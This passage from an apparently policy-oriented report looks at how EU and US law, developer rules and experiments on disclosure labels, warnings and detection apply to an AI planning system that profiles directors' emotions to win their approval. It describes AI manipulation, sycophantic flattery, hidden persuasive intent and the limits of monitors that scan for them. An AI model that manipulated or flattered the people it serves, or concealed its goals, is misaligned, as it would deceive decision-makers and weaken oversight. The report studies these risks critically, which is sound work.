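An emotion model built from emails and chat therefore probably falls outside the ban. This is the Act's most important gap for the board case, since language models work mainly with text and a company already stores years of it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) likewise class software that infers customers' anger from their voices as high-risk, but do not specifically include AI companions that use only language.

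The gap depends on an interpretation that a court could reject. The ban does not mention biometric data. The European Commission limits it to such data by applying the Act's separate definition of an "emotion recognition system", so that the ban matches the Act's other rules on emotion. The Commission's example of harmless text analysis is judging the style or tone of an article, which is milder than building a file on someone's temperament. A director could argue that the ban's broader wording should prevail, but she would probably lose, because the Commission lists all non-biometric inference as out of scope and calls for a narrow reading of bans that carry such large fines.

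The reasons for the ban do not fit this boundary well. Two of them are that inferring emotions from expressions is unreliable and that employers have power over their staff. Unreliability is a reason to treat faces more strictly than text, since studies have found only weak links between expressions and feelings, whereas GPT-4o tracked frustration moderately well from the text of disputes. But an employer has the same power in both cases, and the Act still allows it to infer its managers' emotions from text, the more reliable method.

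The ban does not stop companies from inferring customers' emotions, but a purchasing manager who takes a sales call from a supplier's AI is both a customer and a person at work. The supplier has no authority over her, so it could probably analyse her voice lawfully, as long as it told her and did not use the result for harmful manipulation.

### What the company must tell the directors

The AI Act mainly requires that people be told they are dealing with an AI, rather than what the AI is trying to achieve or what it has inferred about them. Under Article 50(1), providers must design their systems so that people know when they are interacting with one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) add that an AI agent, which carries out tasks with some independence, must also disclose whom it is acting for. A supplier's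 agent that negotiates with a purchasing manager would have to identify both itself and the supplier, and a line in the terms and conditions would not be enough.

The company's own directors might receive no notice that they are using AI. Providers can omit the notice when this is obvious, and the European Commission gives the example of an internal assistant for trained staff who know they are using AI. The exception is narrow, but it would probably cover a board that has worked with the same planning system for a year. Those directors would lose little, because they already know that the system is AI.

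Decision-makers may have less protection when a person passes on the system's words. Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act does not require a notice if someone properly reviews a message and sends it as their own. For example, a planning system could suggest a compliment, and the chief executive could read it, agree with it and email it to the finance director, who would take it as a colleague's own praise. The Commission warns companies not to evade the duty by citing the mere possibility of human review, but here the chief executive has reviewed the message.

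Article 50(3) of the EU AI Act requires deployers to tell people when an emotion recognition system is used on them. The Act defines these systems by their use of biometric data, so the duty does not cover a system that reads only emails. A company that analyses voices does not have to give its reasons under this article, though data protection law may require them. Because the Act bans emotion recognition in most workplaces, the duty matters more on a supplier's sales call. The purchasing manager should be told that software is analysing her emotions, but perhaps not that the supplier plans to raise its offer when she sounds impatient.

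### What applies in December 2026

Article 50 applies from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission. The EU's Parliament and Council had just amended the Act, a change that the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates to 27 July. The amendments kept the bans on manipulation, exploitation and workplace emotion recognition, but gave companies more time to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. Arthur Cox, another law firm, reports that the deadline for systems in areas such as biometrics and employment moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A call centre that infers customers' anger from their voices must therefore tell them it does so now, but has until December 2027 to meet requirements such as risk management and human oversight.

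Those requirements would probably not apply to a planning system that reads only text. The Act's high-risk category for employment covers uses such as hiring, promotion, dismissal and performance monitoring, and a system that seeks a manager's approval does none of these. It would fall into the category if the company also used the system's record of her reactions to decide whether to promote her.

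The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026 and do not concern persuasion. The regulation also weakened the duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures to support that understanding. This change is hard to reconcile with the exception for obvious AI, which is based on the assumption that staff have had proper training.

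Providers of older systems also received extra time to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, explains that this delay did not extend to the other transparency duties. The marks would do little to help a director reading a board paper, because only software can detect them.

### Inferred emotions as personal data

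The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers much of what the biometric definition leaves out. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a system outside the AI Act's bans may still be unlawful under the GDPR. If the emotion model labels the finance director as proud, that label is personal data, even if it is only a guess. Building the model is also profiling, which the GDPR defines as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their behaviour, reliability or performance at work. Both points apply whether the system used her voice or her emails.

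The company therefore needs a legal basis for the emotion model, and consent is a weak one. Under the GDPR, people must be able to refuse or withdraw consent without suffering for it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, considers employees' consent unlikely to be free in most cases because they depend on their employer. The call-centre worker, for example, felt he had to sign to keep his job.

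A company could instead rely on its "legitimate interests". It would have to show that it needs the data for a lawful purpose and that the person's interests do not outweigh that purpose. Getting a plan approved is a lawful purpose, but the system can explain the plan without knowing which decision-makers are vain. The company would also have to justify using old emails for a new purpose, since people wrote them to run the business and could hardly have expected a system to search them for personal weaknesses.

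The GDPR also gives the finance director a right to know why her data is being processed, even when the data came from colleagues' messages. She can request a copy of it, ask for corrections and object to profiling that relies on legitimate interests. These rights give her a better chance of finding out what a system has inferred about her than anything in the AI Act does. They are less useful if she does not suspect that the company keeps an emotion model, because a general privacy notice may mention "communication analytics" but not that the system has recorded her pride.

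Two stricter parts of the GDPR would rarely apply. One gives special protection to health data, which could include a suspected depression but not ordinary pride or anger. The other restricts significant decisions about people that a machine makes alone, but here the director makes the decision under the machine's influence. If the system learned during training to flatter and stores no label for her, she may also find nothing in her file to correct. White & Case reported in summer 2026 that proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation.

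### Consumers, companion users and gig workers

Consumers have stronger protection than managers. EU law on unfair commercial practices prohibits businesses from misleading consumers or pressuring them aggressively, and the European Commission notes that the law has no threshold of significant harm. If a chatbot misled someone into buying a fitness tracker for herself, she could rely on that law, but not if she were buying 500 for her company, because she would be acting in the course of her work.

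An EU directive gives people who work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders, a protection that managers lack. It bars platforms from using automated monitoring or decision systems to process data about workers' emotional or psychological state, whether or not the data are biometric. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The EU could close the gap for emails and chat with a similar rule. The AI Act also lets individual countries give workers more protection, so one of them could extend such a rule to office staff before the EU does.

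American state laws concentrate on companion chatbots. California requires their operators to tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled, and New York requires reminders at least every three hours during long conversations. California exempts bots that a company uses only for its operations, and New York exempts systems for internal purposes or employee productivity. An older California law forbids people from using a bot to sell something or influence a vote in an election while hiding that it is a bot. Its voting provision does not cover board votes.

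In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed broader restrictions on services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally. Its draft would forbid providers from using emotional traps or misleading information to induce unreasonable decisions, even if no significant harm resulted. That wording could describe the system's use of flattery fairly well. But the draft applied to services offered to the public, so it would not cover a company's internal planning system.

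### Rules for the underlying model

The company probably built its planning system on another developer's general-purpose model. The EU's code of practice for such models, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among four serious risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. The code describes this risk as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers". Few other rules mention decision-makers, though the term here seems to mean people such as ministers or the heads of critical industries more than a department manager who approves a budget.

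Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks whether or not they sign. Developers report their assessments to the EU's AI Office but do not have to notify the people a customer's system tries to persuade. A company that adds an emotion model to a carefully tested language model could also create a risk that the developer's tests missed.

Google DeepMind has an exploratory "critical capability level" for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically, in ways that could lead to severe harm (King, 2026, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*). The company tested Gemini 3 Pro for this level using methods that Akbulut and colleagues developed. King counts manipulation as harmful only if it tricks people into harmful choices, so the definition would not cover flattering a board into approving a good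 plan.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks for each new model. The framework now focuses on severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A risk must also meet other conditions, including that OpenAI can measure it and that the harm would be sudden or irreversible. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not qualify, and said it would address it through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

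There is a reasonable case for that decision, because persuasion usually works slowly and through many people, who can often correct its effects, so it may never cause a single catastrophe. But small distortions in thousands of company decisions could add up to serious damage without any of them crossing the threshold. OpenAI has signed the EU's code, so it must still assess harmful manipulation under it, even though its own framework no longer tracks persuasion.

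### Rules for what a model may say

Developers' rules for ordinary conversations may matter more to a manager than thresholds for catastrophe. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how Claude should think and behave, and instructs it not to exploit psychological weaknesses and to appeal to people's emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. The compliment is accurate but not relevant to the plan, so it would break this rule.

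The constitution also says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. The apology to the head of operations passes this test easily, because the system has told her why it is apologising. The compliment would sound quite different if the system added, "I mentioned your forecast because my notes describe you as proud." Unlike the AI Act, this test requires no proof of harm and applies whether the system read a face or an email.

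The test is hard to rely on because the model applies it to itself. A system that a company had trained to win approvals might classify flattery as acceptable, or might describe its motives wrongly. The constitution's honesty rules also concern Claude's own statements. When a chief executive asks for help persuading a colleague, Claude has to weigh the possible harm instead, so the emailed compliment could fall outside these rules, as it falls outside Article 50(1).

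OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for how models should behave, takes a similar position in different terms. Under the spec, models should not steer users to pursue an agenda of their own, including by selective emphasis, and should help people instead of flattering them. It also prohibits manipulating the political views of particular people or groups. However, a planning system pursues its company's agenda openly, and a director's views on a reorganisation are not political in the usual sense, so the general rule against flattery is more relevant to her than the specific rule on manipulation.

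Neither text gives the finance director a legal right against the company. A developer can train its model to follow such rules and can refuse to serve customers who break its terms, but it may never see how a customer uses the model in a boardroom. A company could also run an open-weight model on its own computers and retrain it to remove any restraints the developer built in.

IEEE 7014-2024, a standard on imitated empathy from the engineering association IEEE, sets out ethical practices for designing and using technology that identifies, measures, responds to or simulates emotional states. Its scope is not limited to systems that use biometric data, so it also covers emotion models built from chat messages. The standard is voluntary, but a board could make it binding on its suppliers by contract.

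### Who must disclose what

| Who | What they must disclose | To whom | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of an AI system that talks to people in the EU | That it is an AI; for an agent, also whom it acts for | People it deals with directly, unless its nature is obvious | Yes, though the detail on agents comes from non-binding guidelines |
| Person who reviews an AI-written message and sends it as their own | Nothing under Article 50(1) | The recipient | No duty |
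| Deployer of biometric emotion recognition in the EU | That the system is operating, but not why | Everyone exposed to it | Yes, though most such uses at work are illegal anyway |
| Company that keeps an emotion model under the GDPR | Its purposes and legal basis and, on request, the personal data it holds | The person it describes | Yes, including for inferences from text |
| Developer of a highly capable general-purpose model | Its assessment of harmful manipulation | The EU's AI Office | The code is voluntary; the duty to assess systemic risks is not |
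| Operator of a companion chatbot in California or New York | That it is an AI | Users | Yes, but internal business tools are exempt |
| Anthropic, through its constitution | No fixed notice; influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing is a warning sign | The person Claude is talking to | Not by law |

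## Tests of disclosure and other safeguards

The EU's rules mostly require companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. In several tests, this notice usually did little to reduce persuasion. Telling people that the system is trying to change their minds works better, at least for political opinions. Users like seeing what a system has inferred about them, but studies of these displays did not measure whether people became harder to persuade.

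### Telling people that an AI wrote the message

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and did not tell the rest who wrote it. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it. The abstract of the 2025 preprint gives 94.6% for the two labelled groups together, but the published paper corrects the combined figure to 92.0%.

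Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI label made no detectable difference (an estimated 0.11 points compared with no label, 95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The label called the AI an "expert", which may have offset some distrust, but a plainer label did no better in a later experiment. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support rose by 13.1 points among people who saw a prominent "AI generated" badge and a permanent banner, and by 12.6 points among people who saw neither.

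*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports a similar result with 955 people. An AI that argued against their unfounded beliefs was about equally persuasive whether the researchers introduced it as an AI or a human expert.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that people learned nothing new from their label. In every group, 98–99% knew that they had talked to a chatbot, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. This cannot explain the earlier result from Gallegos and colleagues, because only 31% of their unlabelled group thought an AI had written the message. A more likely explanation for both results is that the messages relied on facts and evidence, which people may judge in much the same way whoever supplies them. Praise could be different, because its value depends on who gives it, but none of these experiments tested praise.

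Some studies find that people resist an AI more than a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that chatbots persuade people despite seeming like AI, but according to a review, *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, their 554 participants gave up more of their belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories when they thought they were talking to a human. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites one experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive with an AI label, and another in which the label made little difference to messages tailored to the reader's personality. If the second result holds more widely, the label would be least useful against a system that models emotions.

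Labels have a clearer effect on pictures. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which warning labels reduced belief in the claims that AI-generated images implied, by 0.21 standard deviations in one and 0.25 in the other. People can treat a picture as evidence that something happened until they learn that an AI made it, whereas an argument about demand does not depend on its author in the same way.

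Disclosure labels can also mislead. The Debrief, a news site, describes a study in which disclosing AI involvement made correct information seem less credible and misinformation more credible. A board that treated the label as a guide to accuracy could trust the inaccurate parts of a proposal.

### Telling people that the system wants to persuade them

A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw the same AI badge with an extra notice: "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." The notice stated the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its goal. Support rose by only 6.3 points in this group, about half as much as in the others. The chatbot had no information about which notice people had seen, so it could not adapt.

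People who saw the full notice argued back more in their heads and felt colder towards the chatbot, but not significantly angrier. They also judged the campaign behind it more harshly. The notice revealed the goal, the method and the concealment together, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered. The order to conceal may itself have alarmed people, and a planning system that openly seeks approval would have no such order to disclose.

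A much vaguer warning worked about as well in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people that someone can prompt a language model to persuade or manipulate, and that it may present information selectively. Participants then talked to GPT-4.1 about housing or to Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions. Warnings reduced the change in their views by 48%. In the second experiment, also telling some people which way the AI would argue made no detectable difference.

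The housing experiment randomly assigned the model to use facts or emotional appeals, and the warning's effect did not vary significantly across tactics and topics. This is evidence that a warning can work against emotional persuasion, though the appeals concerned housing policy rather than the listener's own pride or standing.

The 48% figure is approximate. In the second experiment alone, the general warning's effect narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI also usually argued against the person's starting opinion, and extreme answers tend to move towards the middle when people answer twice. Some of the measured change was therefore probably not persuasion, in which case the warning removed more than half of the real effect.

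People can become harder to persuade without becoming better judges. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot relied on facts and evidence, so some of the people who changed their views less may have discounted good evidence. Neither experiment measured whether people became better at telling strong arguments from weak ones. In the earlier hypothetical example of a manipulated board, a warning that halved the effect of manipulation would cut the approval rate for bad plans from 90% to 55%, but also the rate for good plans from 90% to 75%.

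Warnings had much less effect in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) randomly designated a fifth of a book catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive. On a search page that moved sponsored books towards the top, 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book. When a chatbot was told to promote those books, 61.2% did. Warning people in advance and marking the promoted books "Sponsored" lowered this to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

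People in the political experiments usually had an opinion to defend, whereas the readers had no particular book in mind and may have thought a sponsored book could still be good. If that explains the difference, a warning would help directors most when they already have a view of the plan, and least when they ask the system to choose between suppliers they have never heard of.

Without a warning, few readers noticed the promotion. Of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot, 22.3% reported any bias. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, 14.6% reported bias, but fewer people, 40.7%, chose a sponsored book. If directors were no more alert than these readers, a company that relied on them to notice manipulation would miss most of it.

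### Warnings about flattery

The test closest to the finance director's compliment had a discouraging result. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no banner, and a second saw only that the chatbot was an AI. A third also read, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." A fourth saw that warning plus a statement that such chatbots can harm relationships and well-being.

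The plain AI notice had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective, but did not significantly change how much they thought they were in the right or whether they intended to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such warnings may offer "a false sense of protection".

The experiment does not rule out a small benefit. The stronger warnings lowered participants' belief that they were in the right by an estimated 0.08 to 0.09 standard deviations, and the data are compatible with a reduction of about 0.2. Every participant talked to the flattering chatbot, so the experiment cannot show how much of the flattery's effect remained after a warning.

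Warnings about persuasion may work by prompting people to argue back, but praise contains little to argue with. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, and their warnings did not reduce that feeling. They also note that people often think a bias affects others more than themselves. The finance director could accept that the system flatters people and still take its remark about the supply shortage as a plain statement of fact, because the remark is true.

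### Showing people what the system has inferred

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built TalkTuner, a display beside a chatbot that shows the chatbot's model of the user. They trained simple classifiers on the activations of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, to read its estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The display gives each estimate with a confidence percentage and updates it during the conversation. Users can also change an estimate, and the software then shifts the activations toward the new value and writes a new answer.

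These changes can expose bias. When the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot claimed that there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had suggested some before. Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers, tried the display while asking for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. When one of them lowered his status on the display, the chatbot cut his ten-day holiday in the Maldives to eight days.

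After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, they were more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Five people were uncomfortable seeing the estimates, but participants strongly wanted access to them. If the chatbot was going to have a model of her, one woman said, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it."

Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to the accuracy of its estimates, and correct estimates made people trust it more. This is a problem for a board because a system that correctly describes the finance director as proud of her forecast may seem perceptive, even though describing her correctly is not evidence that the plan is good.

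A more recent tool, the Reflective Layer, shows inferences much closer to those in an emotion model. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) presents the tool, which is designed to analyse a person's exported ChatGPT history and link each inference to the messages behind it. In the paper's illustration, a woman asks for help with a sick-leave note, and the tool infers with 78% confidence that she may feel pressure to work while ill. Such links would usefully supplement the inspectable emotion strengths proposed in *Primal Emotions and AGI*. The finance director could see that the label "proud" was based on two old emails and explain what she had meant.

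Eighteen regular ChatGPT users reviewed 215 inferences about themselves and reacted with more curiosity than distress. Most still found at least one that made them uncomfortable, either because it misrepresented them or because they did not want the system to know or use it. They were much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using the inferences than with the chatbot's provider using them. A company that uses a director's feelings to win her vote is acting like an advertiser, even if it also provides the system.

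Showing people how a chatbot is likely to behave can also increase their trust in it without changing what they do. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, gave people who were designing their own chatbots a chart of its predicted traits, such as empathy and sycophancy. People needed the help, since they misjudged 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. Those who saw the chart trusted their chatbot more than those who did not, but did not revise their designs differently.

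### Detecting manipulation and predicting its effect

Disclosure depends on a company telling the truth, so a board or regulator might also want to scan conversations for manipulation. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested how well such scans match changes in people's beliefs. They recruited 1,035 people in the US and the UK to ask GPT-4o about everyday matters, such as whether to start investing. Before and after the conversation, each person rated a related statement from 0 to 100, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high.

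The researchers randomly assigned people to six versions of the model. Four versions had a hidden incentive, either harmful or beneficial, and instructions to use manipulative tactics. The other two had neither. Within each type, some versions also used a profile of the person, including their personality, values and life goals. The tactics included flattery, moral outrage and hints that a person's peers would judge them, so they appealed to pride, anger and status. The researchers did not compare these tactics in their main results, but they found that a harmful incentive roughly doubled the odds that someone would move towards the harmful belief.

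Shen and colleagues then had GPT-4o score every conversation using detection methods from earlier research. Eight of the nine scores had almost no correlation with how far people's ratings moved, with coefficients between −0.05 and 0.04. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14.

Asking models to predict the change directly worked better. Four models read each conversation and the person's starting rating, then estimated the final rating. Their predictions correlated with the actual changes, with coefficients from 0.38 to 0.46.

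Share of variation explained by the best model = 0.46² ≈ 21%

The best model's typical error was about 20 points, while predicting the same average change for everyone would give a typical error of about 22. That improvement is too small to be much use for predicting how one person will change. Adding demographic details and personality scores made little difference for three of the models and helped the fourth only modestly.

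The detectors may have recognised manipulation despite the near-zero correlations. Honest conversations also change people's minds, so even a perfect detector need not predict how much someone's beliefs will change. But the results suggest that a company could not use manipulation scores to find the conversations that influenced its directors most. Akbulut and colleagues' counts of manipulative cues support the same conclusion. Text can provide evidence of process harm, but investigating outcome harm requires finding out what people believed before and after the conversation.

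A board could check for manipulation with fairly little effort. Each director could write down her view of the plan and her main reason for it before using the system, and again before the vote. If several directors had changed their views substantially and none could give a new reason connected with the plan, the chairman would have grounds to postpone the decision. The method would not prove manipulation, and it would miss a director who had invented a respectable reason afterwards.

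### Safeguards inside the company

Five other safeguards would make a board less dependent on the system's honesty. None appears to have been tested directly with managers facing a manipulative AI.

| Safeguard | State of the evidence | Against the lie about a rival firm | Against the true compliment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking advice outside the chat | Proposed, with some indirect support | Strong, if someone can check the facts | Weak |
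| Asking for neutral wording | Indirect evidence, mostly discouraging | Weak | Possibly strong |
| A second model that criticises the first | Only proposed | Useful if it has independent information | Useful if it can read the conversation |
| Written proposals in a fixed form | Indirect evidence, mixed | Makes the claim easier to check | Strong, if it replaces the chat |
| Barring the system from personal data on approvers | Indirect evidence, mixed | None | Partial |

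Walsh lists checking outside the chat among the defences that followed from the study of consultants and GPT-4, but the study did not test it. The experiment with managers forecasting Nvidia's share price offers some support for consulting colleagues. The check has to be independent to be worth much. If the finance team rebuilds the cost model using the planning system's own sales forecast, the new model will repeat any error in that forecast.

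Walsh also recommends asking for neutral, academic answers instead of confident narratives. This might remove flattery, but much of a model's influence comes from the information it selects. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), adding facts, citations and statistics consistently made people more likely to reverse their position, while an assertive tone was less likely to do so. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr instructed their chatbot to build a logical case "rather than using emotional appeals", and it still moved people by about 13 points. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, neutral wording did not clearly improve accuracy, although the neutral and persuasive explanations were similar in length and reading level.

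**A critical second model.** Walsh describes "judge agents" that criticise another model's output and raise counterarguments while it runs. A company would need to decide whether this critic should look for flaws in the plan, manipulation in the messages or both. On a small sample in Shen and colleagues' study, a model's ratings correlated at 0.57 with those of trained people, which is good enough to flag conversations for a human but not to clear them. A critic built on the same model as the planning system might miss the same problems. The critic should report directly to the board, since the planning system could otherwise summarise the criticism in its own favour.

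The company could require every proposal to follow a fixed form that states its costs, its main assumptions, who would lose from it, the strongest objection and what evidence would change the recommendation. All six directors would read the same text, so the system could not praise one and frighten another. But the form might not make the text less persuasive. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that interactive and customised messages from language models were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The main benefit would be a record that directors could check and compare with later results.

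Argyle and colleagues' result also suggests that removing personal data may do little to reduce persuasion, but o3's results in MindGames suggest that data about what people want may matter a great deal. A ban on personal data would also be hard to enforce. TalkTuner's estimates came entirely from a few turns of conversation, and Monteiro and colleagues' tool could infer stress from a request for help with a note. A system with no access to emails or personnel files could still learn about the finance director every time she asked it a question.

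A stricter arrangement would combine the last two safeguards. The system would submit a written proposal, a human colleague would answer the directors' questions, and the system would never talk to the people who vote. This would prevent it from tailoring compliments in conversation, but it would also prevent the honest apology to the head of operations. The system would not learn that she was angry, so the colleague presenting the plan would have to notice.

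### A sample disclosure for the board

If the company keeps the emotion model, it could show each director this notice before every conversation about the plan:

> This is the company's AI planning system, which the company has instructed to win your approval for the reorganisation plan. It has read your work emails to estimate how proud or angry you are, and how worried you are about your standing. It uses these estimates, which may be wrong, to choose what to say to you. You can view, correct or delete them, or turn this feature off, without your colleagues knowing. You can also ask the finance team for its own assessment before voting.

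The notice covers all three kinds of disclosure. The sentence about winning approval has the best experimental support, while the opening sentence probably adds little for directors who already know the system. The notice also makes clear that the company chose the goal, so a director who objects knows to complain to the company.

This disclosure would leave much hidden. The finance director could look up the entry that describes her as proud, but she would not know which of the system's remarks were based on it. She also could not see what the system told the other five directors unless the company kept a shared record of its messages. The notice does not reveal which facts the system left out of its case. Deleting her entry would not stop any flattery the system had learned in training.

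The promise of control could backfire by raising trust, as accurate estimates did for some of TalkTuner's users. A director who has inspected and corrected her entry may feel that she has dealt with the problem, and listen less critically than she would without the notice. Her corrections would also improve the emotion model. If she changed "angry" to "worried about the workers", the system could better choose which argument to use on her. The company could avoid this by using corrections only to fix the record, not to choose messages.

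The notice could also make directors too suspicious. They might reject a sound plan because they resented the analysis of their emails, much as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants judged the campaign more harshly once they knew its purpose. Some of that resentment would be reasonable, and the company could avoid it by not building the emotion model.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that a disclosure may lose its effect as people get used to it. A board that sees the same 80 words every month may stop reading them. They also point out that such a notice depends on what the company chooses to report, and they argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit. For this board, an auditor could compare the notice with the system's actual instructions, the data it can reach and a sample of what it told each director.
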